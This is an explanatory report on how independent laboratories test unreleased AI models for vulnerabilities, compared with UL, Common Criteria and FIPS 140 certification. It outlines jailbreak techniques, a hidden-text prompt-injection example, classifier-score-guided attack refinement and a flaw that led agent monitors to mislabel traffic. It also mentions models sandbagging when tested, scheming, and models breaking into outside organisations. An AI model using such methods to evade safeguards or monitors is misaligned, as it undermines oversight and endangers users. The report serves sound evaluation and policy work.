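# Pre-release vulnerability testing of AI models by independent laboratories

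## What is pre-release vulnerability testing, and who does it?

In pre-release vulnerability testing, a developer gives an outside organisation early access to a new AI model, so that it can attack the model and report the weak points while the developer still has time to fix them. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This report calls the outside organisation the laboratory, although journalists often use "AI labs" to mean the developers. The laboratory may be a security firm, a nonprofit research group or a government institute. The field is small and new. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it had a few dozen organisations worldwide. No law in force at that time required developers to use them.

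### What the developer hands over, and why

An unreleased model sits on the developer's own servers, so outsiders can't test it without the developer's help. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave testers checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before the final version, and some of its own test results before it released GPT-5. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes while reaching an answer, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose when it detects a test.

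The most sensitive item developers give testers is a version of the model with its safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse, weakened or removed. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it refuses, for example, to help someone make a nerve agent. Others surround it, such as a classifier, a separate program that screens what users type and what the model answers. Testing without safeguards shows what the model is able to do, while testing with them shows how much of that a member of the public could access. OpenAI gave its cybersecurity and biology testers both versions. Developers "frequently" do the same for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests* (Reuters, May 2026) reports that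 Anthropic also gave CAISI documents on its known vulnerabilities and on how its safety mechanisms work.

Time is what developers are least willing to give outside testers. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several laboratories have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI hacking, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

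OpenAI says it has outsiders test its models to catch blind spots, to avoid merely confirming its own beliefs, and to win trust. It publishes summaries of these tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies cannot run tests tied to national security on their own because only governments know certain threats well enough, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for an outside test to establish that a model is safe, but it thinks such tests can check a company's claims and push it to try harder.

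### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax as a weapon, and the chatbot declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Rozen and Godoy recount that CAISI's testers got around Anthropic's safety mechanisms with simpler methods, such as claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both vulnerabilities. Attackers most want a universal jailbreak, a single method that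 works across many different requests.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim of someone else's instructions. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the user's passwords to a stranger. The model reads the user's request and the stranger's line as one stream of text and may follow the stranger's instruction. The damage is limited if the model is a chatbot that can only talk, but if it is an agent that can click, send, buy and run programs, the stranger may take over whatever it can reach. Testers call this agent hijacking.

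### Three kinds of test under one name

"Vulnerability testing" can refer to three different jobs, and news reports often run them together.

Vulnerability testing is the search for weaknesses in an AI model, its safeguards and the product built around it. CAISI, for example, tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. Its testers found a way past the product's security measures that would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI said the attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

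A capability test, by contrast, measures how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's software. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The models' capabilities are alarming, but the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result shows almost nothing about whether a criminal with an ordinary account could get the models to do the same. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's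 *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

Testing can also cover the security of the developer's own computers, including whether an intruder could steal the model or tamper with its training data. Tampering is among CAISI's concerns, since an adversary who corrupted an American model's training data could plant a fault that nobody would see in the finished product. This is ordinary corporate security work with an unusually valuable target, and a laboratory with access only to the model cannot do it.

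The same laboratories usually do both the attacks on safeguards and the capability tests. Both need people who know how to break into things, and often the same version of the model with reduced safeguards. The results of each also affect the other. For example, if a capability test finds that a model is good at hacking, the developer has reason to build stronger safeguards, which testers then have to attack.

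### Commercial laboratories

Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, has been the most visible of the security firms. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded it in 2023, and by August 2026 it had about 45 employees and had raised roughly $80 million from investors, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. A typical job lasts days or weeks. Irregular puts a model in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), instructs it to carry out a cyberattack, scores its performance and recommends safeguards. Most of this work is capability testing. Irregular also ran the 2026 tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the open internet and broke into outside organisations.

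Gray Swan works more directly on safeguards. EA Crux Project's *Evals & Red-teaming*, a secondary source, reports that Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a challenge in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and broke every model. Because a model counts as broken if one attack succeeds, one would expect this result from so many attempts, and it is less damning than it sounds. A developer would want to know how many attempts it took to break a model and whether the successful attack was universal.

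### Nonprofit and public-benefit groups

The best-known outside testers mostly do work other than vulnerability testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures capabilities, chiefly the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. TIME reported that Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests. Apollo Research, which TIME has described as an AI safety nonprofit, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, examines the tests that developers run on their own models.

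Their current work for OpenAI, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, gives a fair idea of what they focus on. Apollo will study whether models could act against OpenAI's wishes unnoticed, METR will assess alignment (whether a model does as its makers intend) and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. The fourth firm, Goodfire, will analyse models while they are still in training. Some of this work, particularly on monitoring, touches on safeguards, but none of it is a search for jailbreaks of the kind UK AISI runs. The phrase "independently evaluated by METR" on a new model therefore does not by itself mean that anyone has tried to get past its safeguards.

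### Government institutes

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast their systems were improving. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory power. The New York Times reported that it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the total is probably somewhat higher. Its budget is £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government announced plans to invest a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Accounts differ on how much access developers give it. The New York Times wrote that the institute's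 researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created, while the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

CAISI is much smaller. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is unlikely to pay for more than a few dozen specialists. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, although the order did not directly mention such a body. Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing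 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November AP reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### From voluntary promises to embedded assessors

OpenAI says it began using outside testers on early checkpoints with GPT-4, released in March 2023. Later that year, seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection AI) promised the White House they would let independent experts check their models for biological and cyber risks. At the Seoul summit in 2024, many leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include support for outside red teaming, meaning attacks on a system with its owner's permission. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) treats those pledges as one sign that outside assessment had become an accepted part of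 AI governance.

In August 2024, the US institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). The UK's AI Security Institute later published the results of two pre-release tests it ran jointly with the US institute, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names at the time and have since dropped it.

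In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings within six days. The Trump administration, which had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome, reversed course, and on 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But in September, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was done. By October, UK AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

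Meanwhile, some testers had begun to doubt that testing should be timed to a model's release. A developer's own staff and systems use a model for some time before the public does, and the accidents of summer 2026 all happened before or apart from any release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The companies moved some way towards that view in the autumn. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first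 phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

### What "developer-funded" can mean

In most of these arrangements, the developer gives the laboratory something of value, and people use "developer-funded" to describe very different things.

The smallest form of support that developers give testers is free access to the model. Even a government institute with its own budget depends on this before a release, because the model is not yet on sale. The next is free computing, which developers provide by waiving charges or giving credits, because a thorough test may run a large model many thousands of times and strain a small nonprofit's budget. METR is funded by donations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure usage. METR takes no other payment from them, but concedes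 that the free use gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors a fee for their work, in money or credits, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. A grant, by contrast, funds research in general and doesn't oblige the recipient to carry out a particular test. The Alignment Project, a UK AISI programme that funds researchers outside the institute, has Amazon Web Services among its backers, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. Amazon also develops models, but its money reaches the researchers through a fund that a government institute runs and other donors contribute to.

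## How does a product-testing laboratory work, and does AI have one?

Manufacturers were paying laboratories to test their products long before language models existed, and governments trust some of these schemes enough to rely on them. Advocates of outside testing for AI often cite such precedents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point to aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the maker doesn't have the final say on its own work. Three other schemes, in which the maker pays the laboratory, are closer to vulnerability testing: Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and much else, and two government programmes for the security of computer products.

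### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector for Boston's fire underwriters, went to Chicago in 1893 to inspect the electrical installations at the World's Fair, and the next year he opened a small laboratory there with insurers' money. The insurers wanted to know which products started fires, and they stood to lose money if he got it wrong. Manufacturers' fees later became the main source of income, once builders, shops and inspectors had begun to look for the UL label.

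UL publishes a standard for each class of product, which committees of manufacturers, regulators and users help to write. Before a product goes on sale, its manufacturer sends samples to UL and pays for the tests. Engineers may overload, overheat, drop or burn the samples. If they pass, the manufacturer may print the UL mark on the product. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced, usually several times a year, to check that the goods match the tested samples. If they don't, UL can withdraw the right to use the mark.

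UL can't forbid a sale, but its mark matters because retailers, local electrical inspectors and the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, insist on it. OSHA requires certified equipment for many workplace uses and decides which laboratories may certify it. The laboratories must be independent of the manufacturers. OSHA recognises roughly 20, so a manufacturer can shop around, which keeps fees down but also gives each laboratory a reason to be lenient.

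The scheme is weakest where it depends on the manufacturer's honesty about the samples. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, whose circuit breakers were in millions of American homes, disclosed that the company had obtained UL listings by deceptive means. Householders could therefore learn very little from the listing, even though UL had tested the breakers.

UL has since split in two. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, the for-profit UL Solutions does the testing, inspection and certification, while its nonprofit parent oversees safety research and standards development. This separates the people who write the standards from those who earn fees by applying them. The separation is incomplete because the nonprofit side still gains when the testing business does well, through its large stake in UL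 Solutions, which has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024.

### Common Criteria

Unlike a toaster, a security product has to withstand people who are looking for a way in. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. North American and European governments merged their national rules into it in the 1990s, and more than 30 countries now accept one another's certificates, within limits.

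The vendor begins by writing a "security target", a document that names the exact product and version, the threats it should resist and the functions meant to resist them. Many kinds of product already have a "protection profile", a standard list of requirements that the vendor's document has to match. The vendor then hires an approved laboratory, which studies the design documents, tests the product, looks for vulnerabilities and writes a report. A government body reviews the report, sends back questions and, if the answers satisfy it, issues the certificate. In the United States this body is the National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs. Agencies that handle national security systems generally have to buy certified products where a suitable profile exists.

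Before a laboratory can take on this work, it must be accredited, which means an outside body has formally found it competent and impartial enough for a given kind of test. A programme at NIST accredits American laboratories. Its assessors visit periodically to check staff, equipment, methods and records against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The vendor picks and pays the laboratory, but has no say over who accredits it or who reviews its report. A laboratory that passes bad products risks losing the accreditation its business depends on.

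Critics have long complained that the scheme rewards paperwork. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth of seven assurance levels, about as high as ordinary commercial products went. The requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, so the certificate, though accurate, was nearly useless to anyone connecting a computer to the internet. The levels mostly reflected how much evidence the vendor had produced about design and testing, so a product with a higher level was not necessarily harder to break into. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the American programme lacked performance measures and had difficulty documenting its effectiveness. The programme later replaced the levels with profiles that specified tests, partly to make the process faster.

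### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is a North American standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or software that do a product's encryption. The US and Canadian governments have run a joint programme to validate modules against it since 1995. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information.

A vendor first defines the module's boundary and lists what is inside it. The module's encryption algorithms next go through automated tests on inputs with known correct answers. An accredited laboratory, paid by the vendor, then checks the documents, the code and the module's behaviour against published requirements at one of four security levels. The higher levels require physical protection, such as a casing that shows or resists tampering. Government reviewers read the laboratory's report, question it and issue a numbered certificate that anyone can look up. The certificate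 applies to the tested version and normally expires after five years.

The best evidence that this testing helps is an early NIST survey of 164 modules undergoing it. The laboratories found security flaws in nearly half of the modules and documentation errors in 96%. Vendors had submitted these products expecting them to pass, so the testing caught real mistakes before government buyers relied on them, though many of the problems were in the paperwork.

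The boundary causes problems because attackers can also target what lies outside it. In 2010 the German security firm SySS showed that it could open certified encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The encryption was sound, but the program on the user's PC, which the certificate didn't cover, checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking code every time. In 2017 researchers found that certified chips from Infineon, some with certificates under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, generated keys weak enough for an attacker to work out the secret half from the public half. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

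Delay is the other standing complaint. Vendors have sometimes waited more than a year for reviewers to reach their reports, and NIST has a project to automate parts of the process because it can't keep pace with the industry. Changing a validated module can mean repeating much of the process, which discourages repairs. In 2013 the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, learned that their module had passed validation even though a bug stopped one of its random number generators from working at all. They left the bug in place, partly because of the cost of changing the module.

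### Where AI models don't fit the pattern

All three schemes begin with a published standard, but vulnerability testing of AI models mostly lacks one. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AEF-1 standard covers the conditions an evaluator needs but doesn't list attacks that a model must withstand. The White House drew up a framework for vetting new models in the summer of 2026 but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a regulatory proposal from OpenAI, found the same gap in the proposal, because the measurement methods, thresholds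 and assessment institutions mostly had yet to be built.

Some of this is because the field is young, and governments are spending money on it. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has £10.5 million for a centre that will develop rigorous standards for AI models, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means*. But more money won't change the fact that if a laboratory publishes the prompts it uses to attack a model, the developer can train the model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. UL doesn't have this problem when it publishes exactly how it sets fire to a door, because fire behaves the same way afterwards. An AI laboratory could partly solve the problem by publishing its method and keeping the particular attacks secret, but the public would then have to trust the laboratory more.

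AI products can also change after testing. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust the classifiers around it at any time, and users may see no sign of the change. OpenAI pointed out that the Astra model UK AISI tested differed from the one OpenAI released, which is the Federal Pacific problem without any suggestion of bad faith. FIPS 140 deals with change by tying the certificate to one version. That would work badly for AI safeguards, since a developer who finds a new jailbreak should be able to block it the next day without losing a certificate. The alternative is to keep testing after release. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, UL Solutions' chief scientist, Robert Slone, discussed why evaluating AI can't be a one-time exercise (Slone, 2026). His company has been making return visits to factories for over a century.

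UL's inspectors arrive unannounced, but the outsiders now working inside OpenAI have far less freedom. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, but OpenAI says they may ask to speak to other staff.

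AI testing is only partly repeatable. A model can give different answers to the same question, but a laboratory can ask it a thousand times and report a rate. Laboratories can also compare models fairly by running the same set of attacks on each. The US Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed, built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lets utilities and others upload a model, attack it and measure how much more robust one model is than another, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. A search for unknown jailbreaks is much harder to repeat. The results depend on who is attacking, how long they have and what they think of, so two competent teams could spend the same week on the same model and report different findings. Common Criteria laboratories have the same problem when they search for vulnerabilities, but the rest of their evaluation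 follows a checklist, whereas the search is most of the work in testing an AI model.

Certification also requires someone to define what counts as passing. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met "pre-established criteria". Attackers broke all 22 models in the Gray Swan challenge, so a workable criterion can't be that nobody can jailbreak the model. It would have to be a rate or an amount of effort, for example the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Measurements of this sort can separate good safeguards from bad ones. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from a nonprofit that now ranks models publicly, reports a hundredfold gap between the safeguards of different leading models. However,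 a ranking doesn't establish how strong safeguards need to be. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers won't know what constituted a passing result in the government's unpublished tests.

Semafor's *View* goes further and says there is little expectation that anyone could certify a model as "safe", because models have so many uses and safety testing depends so much on learning from past mistakes. That seems right about safety in general, but UL's certification of a kettle is narrower and shows only that the kettle meets a standard for kettles. A similarly narrow certificate, stating that a model's biological weapons safeguards withstood 200 hours of skilled attack, would be worth having.

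AI laboratories most obviously lack a certification mark that they can refuse and that buyers demand. A laboratory that finds a serious vulnerability can only tell the developer, and in some cases the public or the government. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would instead give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a covered model, and would generally tie release to the agency's recommendations.

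The US government has shown that it can block access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says that another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, a vendor whose product fails can read the requirement it didn't meet.

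In both government schemes, officials review the private laboratory's work and accreditors check the laboratory itself. AI testing lacks this oversight too. CAISI and UK AISI test models with their own staff, and neither routinely signs off a private laboratory's report. The Federation of American Scientists, which proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, complains that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, 2026). This overlooks the government institutes but is a fair description of the private laboratories. In Britain, a consortium launched in June 2026 is working on an earlier step, a skills framework and a code of ethics for people who assess AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

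### What UL itself does for AI

UL Solutions sells certification for products that contain AI, a service it launched in November 2025 (UL Solutions, 2025). The service assesses robustness and reliability, among other things. Its framework, UL 3115, sets criteria for matters such as privacy, fairness and security.

UL Solutions is open about the considerable limits of its assessments. In the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), Slone explains that an assessment under UL 3115 is a review of documents, without physical testing, and that it doesn't declare an AI system "safe". The framework applies to products that use AI, such as a device that learns and updates itself over the air, and the maker of such a device has often bought the underlying model from somebody else. An assessment could show that the maker has thought about security and kept proper records. It doesn't involve trying to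 jailbreak a new model from OpenAI or Google before release, or measuring how much the model could help a criminal.

### No complete AI laboratory yet

As of early December 2026, no documented AI testing laboratory combines early access to models, funding from developers, staff with security clearances, a published standard and an outside body that checks its reports, though parts of this pattern exist.

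The most ambitious plan is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In mid-September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with other developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, the body through which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves, and that they originally wanted federal oversight. The version with federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

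SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a summary of The Information's reporting for a Chinese financial news site. The working group hadn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job and wanted to supplement its tests, but nobody had worked out how to divide the work.

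People under discussion for the leadership included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two former White House technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The group hadn't yet approached some of these people. SAFA had no confirmed board, budget or staff, and Stan notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. If it starts certifying auditors, it will be an accreditor founded by the companies being tested. Some people in the industry also worry that it could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

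Other organisations each have some features of a product-testing laboratory. Irregular and its competitors have paying customers and early access to models. Scale AI, a data and testing company, agreed to develop tests jointly with CAISI's predecessor, so that a developer could test a model once with Scale and share the results with governments (Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*). That is close to the FIPS 140 division of labour, but without a certificate. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes a published method with 32 scenarios, eight of which check that the product doesn't block harmless messages. The method looks much like traditional product testing, but it tests the filters that companies put around models rather than the models themselves.

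Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has the money and legal form for a testing laboratory, but its announced plan does not include searching AI models for vulnerabilities. It will instead use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines. The lab is an independent nonprofit with £100 million from the government and £100 million in model credits from each of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

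Freedman and Hadfield want Congress to start licensing AI testers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would license "independent verification organizations" to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect this to create a market for testers and eventually to bring in insurers, who currently have no trusted outside assessment to rely on. UL's history makes that plausible, although in UL's case the insurers came first because they were already paying fire claims.

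The companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

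## How does a laboratory look for vulnerabilities in an unreleased model?

A laboratory can attack only the parts of an unreleased model that the developer lets it reach, and developers vary a good deal in what they allow. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, and white-box access adds nearly all of them. The paper is about capability tests, but the search for weak safeguards depends on the same access.

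### What each level of access lets a tester find

The most limited access a developer can offer is the ordinary interface, through which a customer's software would send the model messages, with every safeguard running. Testers can then find whatever a paying customer could find after release, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, but they can't easily tell why an attack failed. If the model doesn't explain how to sabotage a water pump, its training may have made it refuse, a classifier may have blocked the answer, or the model may lack the necessary information. Testers need to know which it was to decide what to try next.

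Testing a version with reduced safeguards mostly settles whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are hiding it. The developer may switch off the classifiers, or supply a "helpful-only" model, which it never trained to refuse. If the helpful-only model gives useless advice about nerve agents, a jailbreak that extracts the same advice hardly matters. If the advice is good, only the safeguards keep it from users, so they need rigorous testing. Testers can also turn the safeguards back on one at a time to see which of them catches a given jailbreak. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported giving outsiders a helpful-only or similarly unrestricted model, while Google DeepMind had only switched off the filters.

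Testers can find gaps in the classifiers faster if the developer shares details about them. A tester who sees only refusals learns only whether each attempt was blocked. If the developer also shows the classifier's score for every message, the tester can reword an attack, see whether the score falls, and keep making changes that lower it. The developer can also let testers run the classifier on its own, or tell them the score at which it blocks a message. When developers withhold these details, it is usually because a leak would help real attackers.

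Reasoning traces (the model's chain of thought) can expose deliberate underperformance. In a prompt injection test, they may also show whether the model noticed the injected instruction and rejected it, or never registered it. Only the first is a defence worth relying on. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, reports that outsiders rarely if ever receive reasoning traces, training data or access to model internals. That seems too strong for reasoning traces, since OpenAI had already shared them with several organisations for GPT-5.

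Access to a model's internals lets testers use other methods of attack. Suppose a tester asks the same forbidden question 100 times and gets 100 refusals. If the developer reveals the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, the tester can still estimate how likely a harmful answer was. With gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, attack software can work towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, can measure how easily somebody could train the refusals away. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or download. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. They also cite work showing that outsiders can reconstruct parts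 of a model's design from its output probabilities, which gives developers a legitimate reason to be reluctant to share them.

A developer's internal documents can save a laboratory from rediscovering what the developer already knows. Useful ones include the model's standing instructions, the topics the developer left out of the model's training data, and transcripts of the developer's own attacks. Outsiders can also use these documents to check a developer's claims, for example by finding that a reassuring result came only from tests with every safeguard on. Developers may share much less. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was more useful than no information but didn't let METR see the results.

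Testers who work on a developer's premises can find weaknesses in its own systems that they couldn't find by testing a copy of the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its staff's AI agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The employee found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's software to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But being on site doesn't guarantee good access. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer investigating how its models had broken into the company Hugging Face, they couldn't question the model involved.

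The agreements OpenAI signed in November allow more access. Assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk to researchers, as each assessment requires, ITPro reported. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

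### How long testers get

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies reported the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before a release. OpenAI reported between two and three weeks, Google DeepMind between three and five, and xAI more than five. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

By the summer of 2026, several testers felt that testing conditions were getting worse. Some told Axios that they now had days to test a model, where they used to have weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they reached its request limit before they could run any large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing periods were short and the requests limited because companies give access voluntarily.

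In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues estimate that up to about three weeks is enough to run existing tools and find the obvious weaknesses. It usually isn't enough to design a new kind of attack, adapt one to an unfamiliar model or rerun a test that broke. Longer testing causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so a laboratory that starts a month early may end up reporting on a version nobody will use. Testing an early version at length and then briefly checking the final one would avoid most of these problems. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers both early checkpoints and the final candidates.

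### What the EU Code asks for

The most detailed official terms for independent testing are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to having qualified independent testers examine their most advanced models. Developers are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if they looked early for a qualified tester and couldn't find one.

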